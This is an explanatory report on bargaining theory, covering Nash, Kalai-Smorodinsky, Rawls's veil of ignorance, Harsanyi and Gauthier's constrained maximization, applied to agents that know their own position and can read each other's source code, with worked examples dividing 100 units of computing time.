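# Bargaining between agents that know their own position and can read each other's source code

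## The bargaining problem and the example used throughout

Two parties face a bargaining problem when both could gain from any of several agreements but they disagree about which is best. Examples include a union and an employer negotiating wages, or two states that would both rather agree on a border than fight over it. The mathematical theory of such problems goes back to the American mathematician John Nash, and since the 1950s philosophers have used it to work out which social rules people with conflicting interests could all accept.

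The bargaining problem in this report is what two agents can agree on when each knows its own position and can read the other's source code. An agent's position is the set of facts about it that affect what it can get from a bargain: its values, its resources, what it could get elsewhere, and its decision procedure. AI agents may end up in this situation. For example, a program that bargains for a company can know what it wants and what it has to offer, and it may be able to read the other side's program before the talks begin. This is nearly the opposite of some well-known routes to a fair agreement, which withhold knowledge from the people choosing. Behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it.

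The classical theory of bargaining in Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) assumes that two bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's preferences. People rarely come close to meeting these assumptions, but agents that read each other's code might come closer, so Nash's theory is a natural place to start.

### Wanting the same outcome and wanting different ones

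A game, in the technical sense, consists of some players, the actions open to each, and a number for each player (its payoff) for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player can raise its own payoff by changing its action alone. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. One might hope that equilibria would be efficient, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard proof that they need not be. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the traditional payoffs, with the row player's number first:

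| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gets a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So in the game's only equilibrium both defect and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both cooperated. Each player's security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does, is also 1, because a defector never gets less than that.

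Promising to cooperate doesn't obviously help, because the promise doesn't change the payoffs in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives the example of two soldiers who must each decide whether to stay at their mortars or run. A pledge to stay is hard to believe, and a soldier who believes the other's pledge can exploit it by running, so they need some way to chain themselves to the mortars.

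The players in this game at least agree about where they would like to end up. In Chicken they don't. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or dare. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, give 0 to a driver who dares against a swerver, −1 to one who swerves against a darer, and −10 to each in a crash. With −0.5 each if both swerve, the table is:

| | Other swerves | Other dares |
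|---|---|---|
| Swerve | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Dare | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves. Both are efficient, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver dares with probability 1/19, which gives each an expected payoff of about −0.53 and leaves a small chance of a crash. A driver's security level is −1, because swerving guarantees at least that much. The disagreement point, meaning what the parties get if they reach no agreement, is far lower. It is the crash payoff of −10 each, because two drivers who both dare have in effect made incompatible demands.

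*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) defines a bargaining problem roughly as a game with several efficient equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences. It contrasts bargaining problems with the social dilemmas common in AI research, which, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, have only one obvious form of cooperation. The difficulty in such collective-action problems is trusting the other side to do its part, whereas two agents in a bargaining problem could trust each other completely and still fail to reach an agreement because each expected the other to give way.

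The line between the Prisoner's Dilemma and a bargaining problem is a little blurry. Suppose the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can sign a binding contract. They might agree that both cooperate, but they might also agree that one always cooperates while the other defects on the toss of a coin. That contract is worth 1.5 to the first and 4 to the second, and both do better than the 1 they get without a contract. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes this point with soldiers who throw dice to settle which of them may flee. So the Prisoner's Dilemma also contains a bargaining problem, which is easy to overlook because an equal split at 3 each is so obvious.

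The drivers in Chicken can do something similar by tossing a fair coin, with the winner daring and the loser swerving. Ex ante (before the coin lands), this is worth −0.5 to each driver. Ex post (after it lands), the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −1. The loser would prefer a second toss, but it has no better move than to swerve when the winner is about to dare, so the agreement holds. (An agreement that both swerve is also worth −0.5 to each, but it doesn't hold because either driver gains by daring.) Stastny and colleagues note that the coin toss is an attractive answer because the game is symmetric. If the parties differ in what they want or what they can get, there may be no equally obvious candidate.

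### A hundred units of computing time

Two agents, A and B, have 100 units of computing time to divide. A values every unit it gets at 1, while B values each of its first 50 units at 1 and any further units at 0. If they fail to agree, both get 0.

A simple way to turn this into a game is the Nash demand game, which *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes among its tests of language models. Both sides name a share at the same time. If the shares fit within the total, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. For A and B, any two demands that add up to exactly 100 form an equilibrium, because asking for more would leave both with nothing and asking for less gains nothing. These equilibria are efficient unless they give B units it cannot use, so the efficient ones are all the divisions from 50/50 to 100 for A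 and 0 for B. There are also equilibria in which both get nothing. For example, if both demand all 100, neither can do better by changing only its own demand.

Equilibrium therefore rules out very few divisions. To pick one, we need a bargaining solution, which is a rule that takes the set of achievable payoffs and the disagreement point and returns a single division.

Nash's rule is to maximize the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If *u* stands for a party's payoff and *d* for its disagreement payoff, the rule picks the achievable pair with the largest value of

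(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) × (*u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>).

Both disagreement payoffs are 0 in the example, so the product is A's units times B's useful units. It is 2,400 at 60/40 and reaches its maximum of 2,500 at 50/50, so the Nash solution is 50/50.

Nash justified multiplying by showing that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The outcome must be efficient. Parties in symmetric situations must get the same. The outcome must not depend on the units used to measure each party's satisfaction, since there is no natural scale for comparing A's satisfaction with B's. The fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the contentious one. It requires that removing options other than the chosen one does not change the choice.

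Nash's argument can be applied directly to the computing example. If B could use all 100 units, the situation would be symmetric, and the first two conditions would force a 50/50 split. B's actual limit removes the outcomes in which B gets more than 50 units' worth of value, but 50/50 is still available, so by independence it is still the answer.

Many people find that hard to accept. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) gives the objection that options nobody ends up choosing can still affect each side's power, so a rule that ignores their removal cannot reflect the change. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms, which also leads to a unique answer. Their rule moves both parties the same fraction of the way from the disagreement point to the best each could hope for. A's best case is 100 and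 B's is 50, so the efficient division under this rule gives A 66.7 and B 33.3, two thirds of the way for both.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with a monotonicity condition. Roughly, if new options let one party get more at every level of payoff to the other, and the other's range of possible payoffs stays the same, then the first party shouldn't end up worse off. Nash's rule can violate this. For example, two other agents might have a disagreement point of 0 each and efficient options that run in straight lines from (0, 100) through (75, 75) to (100, 0). Nash's rule gives them 75 each. If the options improve to a straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 70), the second agent can get at least as much as before at every payoff to the first, and usually more. Yet Nash's rule now picks (100, 70), so the second agent loses 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule instead raises both agents' payoffs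 from 75 to about 76.9.

No rule has both properties while also meeting the other standard conditions, as *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, prefers Nash's solution, partly because it also emerges from models of haggling. In the best-known of these, the parties take turns making offers, and each refusal carries some risk that talks collapse. As that risk shrinks toward zero, the agreement they reach approaches Nash's. This seems like decent evidence about what impatient bargainers would do under that procedure. It is weaker evidence about agents that bargain in some other way, and it doesn't show that B's limit ought to be irrelevant.

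### When A can walk away

Now suppose A has an outside option, something it can get by walking away from the bargain, worth 60 to it. B still gets 0 if there is no deal, so the disagreement point becomes (60, 0).

| | Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside option | 0, 0 | 50 / 50 | 66.7 / 33.3 |
| A can walk away with 60 | 60, 0 | 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 |

A will refuse any deal that gives it less than 60, so the two are bargaining over the remaining 40. Nash's rule maximizes (*u*<sub>A</sub> − 60) × *u*<sub>B</sub>, which splits the 40 equally and gives A 80 and B 20. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the most A can gain is 40, and the most B can gain is also 40, because A would refuse to give it more. Since these maximum gains are equal, the rule gives both agents equal gains, which is again 80/20. The two rules now agree because B can get at most 40,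 so its limit of 50 has no effect.

That calculation counts only the deals A would accept. Treutlein defines a party's best case over all achievable deals, including those the other side would reject. Under that definition, B's best case is 50 instead of 40, and the split becomes 77.8/22.2. The narrower definition seems better here. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* states the principle behind it, which is that outcomes voluntary bargaining clearly cannot reach shouldn't influence the result.

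Either way, A does much better than before because failing to agree would hurt it less, not because it has become more deserving or wants computing time more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a threat advantage. Under Nash's rule, each extra unit that A's outside option is worth gives A half a unit more in the agreement, so an option worth 30 would give it 65. An agent that knows its own position knows about this advantage, so it has an obvious reason to reject any procedure that would make it forget its position.

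### What code adds to a promise

Source code is the text, written in a programming language, that determines what a program does. A person may sincerely promise to cooperate and later change their mind, but a program does whatever its code dictates, given its inputs. Someone who reads the code, and knows it is the code that will run, can therefore in principle work out how the program will act, even in situations nobody has thought to ask about.

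This matters most for conditional promises such as "I'll cooperate if you will", which are easy to make and hard to check. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes how code can make such a promise definite, as a program that cooperates if and only if it can verify that the other program will cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a pair of suitable programs can make mutual cooperation a program equilibrium, in which neither side gains by submitting a different program. The paper uses "program" broadly, to include company bylaws and government constitutions as well as software and the weights of a neural network, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. It also stresses that access is usually partial in practice. For example, a company may let outsiders put questions to its model while keeping the weights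 secret.

Code can also expose an agent's values, and so reveal when the agent is lying about them. Suppose the parties use the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B pretends it could use all 100 units. If A believes this, they split the units 50/50 and B gains 16.7 units by lying. If A can see in B's code that B can use only 50, the lie fails. (Under Nash's rule B would have no reason to lie, since it gets 50 either way.) A could also invent an outside option worth 60 and so collect 80. Reading A's code might not expose this lie, because whether another supplier has offered A something worth 60 is a fact about that supplier and needn't appear in A's code.

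## What the veil of ignorance does in Rawls and Harsanyi

An outside option worth 60 raises A's share from 50 units to 80 under Nash's rule. The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument that an advantage like this shouldn't count. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published in 1971), he asks what principles people behind the veil of ignorance would choose for their society's basic institutions. He calls their imaginary situation the original position.

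### What the parties know

People in the original position don't know their class, their wealth, or how clever or strong they are. They don't know what they want out of life or whether they enjoy taking risks. They also don't know how rich their society is or which generation they belong to. But they know general facts about economics and psychology, and they know that they will want what Rawls calls primary goods, which help with almost any plan of life: liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the conditions for self-respect. This knowledge lets them rank possible societies. Each person tries to advance their own aims as far as possible, with neither goodwill nor envy toward the others.

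Behind the veil of ignorance, nobody can tailor the terms to suit themselves or usefully hold out for better ones, because they don't know which terms would favor them. Since everyone has the same information and reasons in the same way, whatever convinces one person convinces all of them. Rawls concludes that we can study the agreement by looking at the choice of one person selected at random, which turns the bargaining problem into a problem of individual choice.

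Rawls objects that ordinary bargaining rewards threat advantage. In an example he takes from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, Luke plays the piano, Matthew plays the trumpet, and they have to divide up the evenings. Matthew would rather they both play at once than have silence, while Luke would prefer silence. Braithwaite's analysis gives Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17, because Matthew has less to fear if they fail to agree. Rawls then supposes that Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke is playing. By the same reasoning, Matthew may drum whenever he likes. Rawls thinks the mistake is to accept whatever disagreement point the parties happen to have, and he designed the original position to supply a fairer one.

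The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* draws a similar contrast with John Locke, whose parties know everything about themselves when they make their social contract. On Rawls's reading, the propertied men could use that knowledge to keep political rights for themselves, and the others would rationally agree in order to get the benefits of political society.

Rawls also has a more practical reason for the veil. He thinks that with full knowledge, the bargaining problem would be too complicated for anyone to solve at present, and a requirement of unanimity would settle only a few obvious cases. If he is right, agents with full knowledge would have trouble reaching agreement, but his argument doesn't show that it would be irrational for them to use what they know. Rawls openly defines the original position "so that we get the desired solution", and he excludes knowledge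 of threats because he thinks threats are irrelevant to justice.

### Rawls's case for maximin

Rawls argues that the parties would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group. He compares this choice to following the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

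Rawls thinks maximin is a reasonable rule under three conditions, though not in general: the chooser has no basis for judging how likely the outcomes are, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes that the other options might bring. He argues that the original position meets all three conditions. The veil removes the information the parties would need to work out their chances. His principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, so the parties have little reason to gamble for more. The alternatives might permit something intolerable, such as serious losses of liberty for some people for the sake of greater benefits to others.

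The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was absurd. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight to get there. The plane might crash, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is. He raises a similar objection to the difference principle. Suppose a doctor has one dose of antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. The dose would cure the healthier patient completely or give the cancer patient a few more months. On Harsanyi's reading, the difference principle gives the dose to the cancer patient, who is worse off. He allows that maximin sometimes gives sensible results, but only when maximizing expected utility would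 do about as well.

Rawls gives an even starker case. One option pays either 0 or *n*, and the other pays either 1/*n* or 1. Someone following maximin always picks the second, even if *n* is a million and the guaranteed minimum is a millionth. Rawls replies that choices like this don't come up between whole societies with equal liberties and open opportunities, where the extra income of the better-off presumably covers costs such as their training and so helps everyone. That may be right about societies, but it doesn't help when somebody has to divide a fixed stock between two claimants, and Rawls says that his theory isn't about such cases.

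Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the disagreement to the continuity axiom, which is roughly the assumption that a small enough risk of even a terrible outcome is worth taking for a gain. A follower of Rawls could deny this for outcomes like the loss of basic liberties. Daskal thinks this might save part of Rawls's principle of liberty but not the difference principle, and a somewhat lower income is indeed hard to see as a loss of that kind. Rawls later moved some way in this direction. He treated maximin as inessential to his case, and conceded in his preface to the revised edition that the argument for the difference principle will probably never be as strong as the arguments for liberty and opportunity.

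### Harsanyi's case for equal chances

Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment in 1953, before Rawls published his. Harsanyi's veil is thinner, because the chooser knows everyone's circumstances and desires and is unaware only of which person it is.

The argument has three premises. A rational chooser maximizes expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A chooser that could turn out to be any of *n* people should give each possibility a probability of 1/*n*. And different people's utilities can go on a single scale. If *u*<sub>1</sub> is the first person's utility, *u*<sub>2</sub> the second's and so on, the expected utility of joining a society is

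(*u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *u*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*,

which is just the average utility of its members. So the chooser picks the society with the highest average.

Rawls objects mainly to the equal probabilities. They come from the principle of insufficient reason, the idea that possibilities are equally likely if we have no evidence favoring any of them. Rawls argues that a probability without evidence is a poor basis for such an important decision, especially one that the parties have to justify to their descendants. In his view, assuming equal probabilities is a roundabout way of assuming the principle of average utility.

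According to Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, Harsanyi answers that equal probabilities may be morally required because they give everyone's interests the same weight from the start. This is a decent answer, but it concedes part of Rawls's point, since 1/*n* now rests on a view about fairness rather than an estimate. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the whole dispute reflects different moral ideals. Rawls builds autonomy and reciprocity into his model, Harsanyi builds in impersonality, and neither makes a technical mistake about decision theory.

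Rawls also doubts that the average means anything to the person choosing. An expected utility normally measures how good the outcomes would be by the chooser's own values, but here each term in the sum reflects a different person's values. The parties could make the sum well defined by agreeing on shared rules for comparing people's satisfactions, but Rawls replies that only people with no firm aims of their own could let such rules decide what was good for them.

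### Other answers from behind the veil

More recent work has mostly added possible answers. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, describes Lara Buchak's middle position, in which the parties know the probabilities but are as cautious about risk as anyone reasonably could be. They give extra weight to the worse-off without ignoring anybody. Stefánsson instead supposes that the parties are unsure of the probabilities and dislike being unsure. Many people would pay more to bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one that has either two heads or two tails, even if they put the chance of heads at 50% in both cases. Parties with this attitude would choose a form of egalitarianism that differs from the views of Rawls, Harsanyi and Buchak. Stefánsson acknowledges that one could take all this to show that the veil doesn't settle the debate, which seems right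 insofar as the veil itself doesn't determine how cautious to be.

Chung tries to avoid the problem by finding a case where attitudes to risk don't matter. In Chung's model of an economy, if people's productive abilities differ enough, utilitarianism gives everyone more well-being than Rawls's principles do. This is possible because Rawls's principles distribute primary goods, which aren't the same as well-being. Any rational party would then choose utilitarianism, whatever it thought about probabilities.

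It can also be difficult to keep the parties ignorant. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, imagine people choosing whether a first generation should save for a second one, which will exist only if the first decides to have descendants. If the choice causes the second generation to exist, the people choosing can't belong to it. They can therefore work out that they are the first generation, and if they care only about their own standard of living, they will save nothing. To block this inference, Gustafsson and Mogensen propose that the parties should treat their choice as evidence about which principles their society follows, and not as a cause of them. With a further assumption about how the parties choose over time, this proposal leads to average utilitarianism.

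### Dividing the computing time

Suppose someone has to divide the 100 units of computing time without knowing whether they will be A or B. Like Harsanyi's chooser, they know how much each agent can use. Maximin and average utility both require comparing A's payoffs with B's, which Nash's rule avoids, so we assume that each unit an agent can use is worth the same to A as to B.

Maximin selects 50/50, because every other efficient division leaves B with less than 50. Average utility doesn't single out a division, because every efficient division from 50/50 to 100/0 has a total of 100 and so an average of 50. If a unit were worth even slightly more to A than to B, giving A everything would maximize average utility. If the chooser were risk-averse and valued each position at the square root of its useful units, 50/50 would have the highest average, at 7.07, compared with 5 for 100/0. Rawls accepts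 that enough risk aversion brings average utility close to the difference principle.

Now give A its outside option of 60 again. If the agreement binds both agents, neither rule changes its answer. But suppose A can still leave after learning who it is. It would abandon a 50/50 agreement, since leaving is worth 10 more, and B would get nothing. A chooser who foresees this has to look among the agreements that A would keep:

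| | Maximin | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| A cannot leave | 50/50 | Any division from 50/50 to 100/0 |
| A can leave with 60 | 60/40 | Any division from 60/40 to 100/0 |

Even a 60/40 split lasts only if A can't reopen the talks. A would lose nothing by walking away from it, and bargaining again with positions known would give A 80 under Nash's rule.

Rawls uses the term "strains of commitment" for the burden of keeping an agreement once you know your place in it. He thinks people can't agree in good faith to terms that they might be unable to keep. He uses this against the principle of average utility, which could require someone to accept worse prospects for a whole lifetime because others gain more. In the example, that person would be B at 100/0. Peres (2021) similarly argues in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* that the worst-off would take little comfort in hearing that they once had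 the same chances as everyone else. Under maximin, they at least know that any other arrangement would have left somebody as badly off or worse.

When A has an outside option, however, the strain of a 50/50 agreement falls on A. Rawls tells better-off people who complain about the difference principle that their well-being depends on everyone's cooperation, and that they already enjoy advantages to which they had no prior claim. This is a reasonable answer to people who couldn't live well outside their society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls sees no sense in asking what part of someone's benefits exceeds what they would have had outside society altogether. But A can get 60 without B's cooperation, so in A's case the question has a definite answer.

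### Ignorance as insurance

Rawls describes the parties as insuring themselves against the worst outcomes, much as two farmers might insure each other against crop failure. The farmers know that exactly one of their crops will fail, with equal chances for each. The surviving crop will be worth 100 and the other nothing. If each farmer's utility is the square root of the money they receive, each has an expected utility of 5 on their own. If they agree to split the surviving crop equally, each is sure of 50 and has a utility of 7.07, so both want the agreement.

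Suppose a reliable forecast then announces whose crop will fail, before they have signed. The lucky farmer no longer has any selfish reason to share. Judged ex ante, the forecast has cut both farmers' expected utility from 7.07 to 5, although it told them nothing false. The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew attention to this effect in 1971, and economists now call it the Hirshleifer effect: public information can make everyone worse off by arriving before they have insured each other. (A forecast that helped the farmers save the crop might still be worth having.)

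The forecast does no harm if the farmers have already signed and a court will enforce the contract. So the insurance depends on ignorance at the time of signing and on something that makes the lucky farmer pay later. Rawls's theory uses a sense of justice instead of a court. He assumes that the parties all have one and all know this, so they can rely on each other to keep to the principles. He also admits that people in ordinary life know their situation and can exploit it if they wish.

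Agents that have always known their positions never had a chance to agree to terms without that knowledge. They need either terms that each would accept while knowing its position, which David Gauthier and Ken Binmore looked for in their theories of the social contract, or a substitute for the earlier agreement. One candidate is updateless choice, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen if it had not known its position.

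## Agreements between parties who know who they are

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that self-interested people who know who they are would still agree on fair terms and keep to them. His bargainers know their own talents and resources and each other's preferences, so nobody can bluff. No court or police force holds them to the result. Two agents that can read each other's code are in a fairly similar situation.

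### Gauthier's bargaining rule

Gauthier's bargainers begin by claiming the most they could get from cooperating. The claims usually clash, so the parties then make concessions, which Gauthier measures as a fraction of what each party stood to gain. If a party starts with *d*, claims *m* and ends up with *u*, its relative concession is

(*m* − *u*) / (*m* − *d*).

This is 0 for a party that gets its whole claim and 1 for a party that gains nothing. Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession picks the outcome that makes the largest concession as small as possible. In the computing example, A claims 100 units, B claims 50, and both start from 0:

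| Division (A/B) | A's concession | B's concession | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60/40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 66.7/33.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 80/20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The rule therefore gives 66.7/33.3. This matches the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, because conceding a third of your possible gain is the same as keeping two thirds of it.

Gauthier defends the rule by arguing that, since the parties are equally rational, nobody can expect another person to make a larger concession than they would make in that person's place. At 50/50, A gives up half its claim and B gives up nothing. A could reasonably complain about this, but the complaint depends on measuring concessions as fractions of a claim, which a defender of Nash's rule would reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes another drawback of Gauthier's rule, which Nash's rule doesn't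 share. After a group of more than two divides something by Gauthier's rule, applying the rule again to only some members' combined shares may give a different division among them.

### Why keep the agreement?

In Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, a character called the Foole says that it is sometimes reasonable to break a promise, especially if the other side has already done its part. Gauthier answers that people can choose dispositions, meaning settled ways of choosing actions, as well as actions themselves.

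A straightforward maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximizer does its part in a fair and efficient arrangement if it expects the others to do theirs and it does better than if everyone acted independently. Otherwise, it behaves like a straightforward maximizer, so it doesn't knowingly let anyone exploit it.

Suppose everyone can see everyone else's disposition. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, two constrained maximizers get 3 each, while any other pair defects and gets 1 each. Nobody can get the payoff of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, because constrained maximizers won't cooperate with a known exploiter. So constrained maximization never does worse than the alternative and sometimes does better.

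### How well the parties must recognize each other

People can't see each other's dispositions this clearly. Gauthier therefore assumes that people are translucent, so others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. He calculates how translucent they must be for constrained maximization to be rational.

He sets the payoff for exploiting someone at 1 and the payoff for being the victim at 0. Mutual cooperation pays *u*<sub>C</sub> and mutual defection pays *u*<sub>D</sub>, which is lower. Three more numbers matter:

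- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognize each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained maximizer will manage to exploit it.
- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

A straightforward maximizer gets *u*<sub>D</sub> from most encounters. With probability *rq*, it meets a constrained maximizer and exploits it, which adds 1 − *u*<sub>D</sub>. Its expected payoff is

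*u*<sub>D</sub> + *rq*(1 − *u*<sub>D</sub>).

A constrained maximizer gains *u*<sub>C</sub> − *u*<sub>D</sub> when it cooperates with another of its kind, which happens with probability *rp*. It loses *u*<sub>D</sub> when a straightforward maximizer exploits it, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. Its expected payoff is

*u*<sub>D</sub> + *rp*(*u*<sub>C</sub> − *u*<sub>D</sub>) − (1 − *r*)*q* *u*<sub>D</sub>.

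Setting the second payoff above the first and dividing through by *rq*(*u*<sub>C</sub> − *u*<sub>D</sub>) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*<sub>D</sub>)/(*u*<sub>C</sub> − *u*<sub>D</sub>) + (1 − *r*)*u*<sub>D</sub> / [*r*(*u*<sub>C</sub> − *u*<sub>D</sub>)].

In his example, each party gets 2/3 from mutual cooperation and 1/3 from mutual defection. The first term is then 2 and the second is (1 − *r*)/*r*, so *p*/*q* must exceed (*r* + 1)/*r*. If half the population are constrained maximizers, the ratio must exceed 3. It is 3.33 if they recognize each other two thirds of the time and a fifth of the straightforward maximizers they meet exploit them. Their expected payoff is then 0.411, slightly more than the 0.400 that straightforward maximizers can expect. If only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, the ratio must exceed 11.

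With perfect code-reading, *q* = 0 and the ratio is undefined, but the payoffs can be compared directly. A straightforward maximizer gets *u*<sub>D</sub>. A constrained maximizer gets *u*<sub>D</sub> + *rp*(*u*<sub>C</sub> − *u*<sub>D</sub>), which is higher as long as it has any chance of meeting and recognizing another constrained maximizer. Even a small minority of constrained maximizers would therefore do better than the straightforward maximizers.

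*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) refines the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation. Franssen also objects that the argument works only for one person entering a population of simple rule-followers, not for a population of people who are all choosing rationally. The calculation does treat *r* as fixed, although *r* depends on what everyone chooses. With the recognition rates in the example, constrained maximization does better only if more than three sevenths of the population (about 43%) already practice it. Below that level, each person does better as a straightforward maximizer, and if they all become one, cooperation disappears. Perfect code-reading removes this threshold. Even then, a lone constrained maximizer among straightforward maximizers does only as well as they do, so a population without constrained maximizers could stay that way.

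### Danielson's programs

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson implemented the idea of visible dispositions by writing agents as computer programs that can inspect each other before they act. Some always cooperate and others always defect. A conditional cooperator, which resembles Gauthier's constrained maximizer, cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator also checks whether its cooperation is needed, so it cooperates only with programs that would cooperate if it did and defect if it didn't.

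With the payoffs used earlier, the program in each row gets:

| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Unconditional defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

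The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as the conditional cooperator against every program, and better against unconditional cooperators, which it exploits. Danielson concludes that it is the more rational design. This is awkward for Gauthier, who wanted to derive something like ordinary morality from self-interest, because ordinary morality doesn't permit cheating people just because they are trusting. The reciprocal cooperator's advantage would disappear if unconditional cooperators died out, which seems likely if programs that earn little get replaced. But it would last as long as somebody kept making unconditional cooperators.

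Danielson's programs also show that "cooperate with those who will cooperate with you" is harder to program than it sounds, because if each program runs the other to find out what it will do, neither ever finishes.

### Faking the disposition

An obvious objection to Gauthier is that it would be even better to seem like a constrained maximizer without being one. His calculation already allows for this, since good fakers raise *q*. He adds that constrained maximizers have a reason to get better at spotting fakers. But fakers have just as much reason to get better at hiding, and he doesn't show that the spotters will win.

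People may cooperate partly because they think they are easier to read than they really are. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. In their model of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player *b*. A player who plans to cooperate expects the other to cooperate with probability *β*, but to notice a switch to defecting with probability *α* and then defect too. The expected payoff is *βb* − *c* from cooperating and (1 − *α*)*βb* from switching, so cooperating is better if *αβb* > *c*. For example, if the benefit is three times the cost, *αβ* has to be above 1/3.

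In this model, only the player's beliefs matter, so a player who mistakenly believes that others can read its disposition has as much reason to cooperate as one who believes this correctly. An agent that knew exactly what others could see would cooperate for this reason only if they really could read its disposition. To fake a disposition in front of perfect code-readers, it would have to show them code other than the code it runs.

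### Acting on the disposition

It may be rational to acquire a disposition but not to act on it. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh divides Gauthier's argument into two steps. The first is that acquiring the disposition to cooperate with others who have it benefits you, and the second is that once you have it, acting on it is rational. Derek Parfit gives a counterexample to this kind of inference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though the crazy things he does under its influence are irrational.

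Gauthier replies that when people's choices depend on each other, we should assess their dispositions and count an action as rational if it comes from the best disposition. Ken Binmore, an economist and game theorist, thinks this contradicts the logic of game theory, because defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma pays more whatever the other player does. Sugden disagrees in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*. On his reading, the payoffs record what each player would prefer if they were choosing between the outcomes alone, and don't by themselves determine what it is rational to do in a game with someone else.

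Sugden interprets constrained maximization as a form of team reasoning, in which people ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the others will do?" He illustrates the difference with two soccer players who must each go left or right without talking. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, an 11% chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. Going right is best for each player only if the other goes right, so asking "What should I do?" doesn't settle which way to go. If they ask "What should we do?", they can easily see that both should go right.

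Sugden's reading makes Gauthier's view coherent, but it doesn't give someone who asks only the second question a reason to switch to the first. The problem is less serious for a program that can't change, because nobody can reconsider after its designer has chosen the code. An agent that can revise its own code faces the same temptation as Hobbes's Foole, to break an agreement when doing so benefits it.

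### Agreements that enforce themselves

Binmore's own theory doesn't rely on dispositions of this kind. He thinks a society's social contract has to be an equilibrium because nothing outside the society can enforce it. Judges and police officers are members of society too, with their own reasons for what they do.

As Skyrms (2022) explains in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life and the Shadow of the Future*, Binmore treats social life as one large repeated game, which he calls the Game of Life. Repetition lets people punish each other. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, each player can cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who defects gains 2 once (5 instead of 3) and then loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). So cooperation is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is always at least one half.

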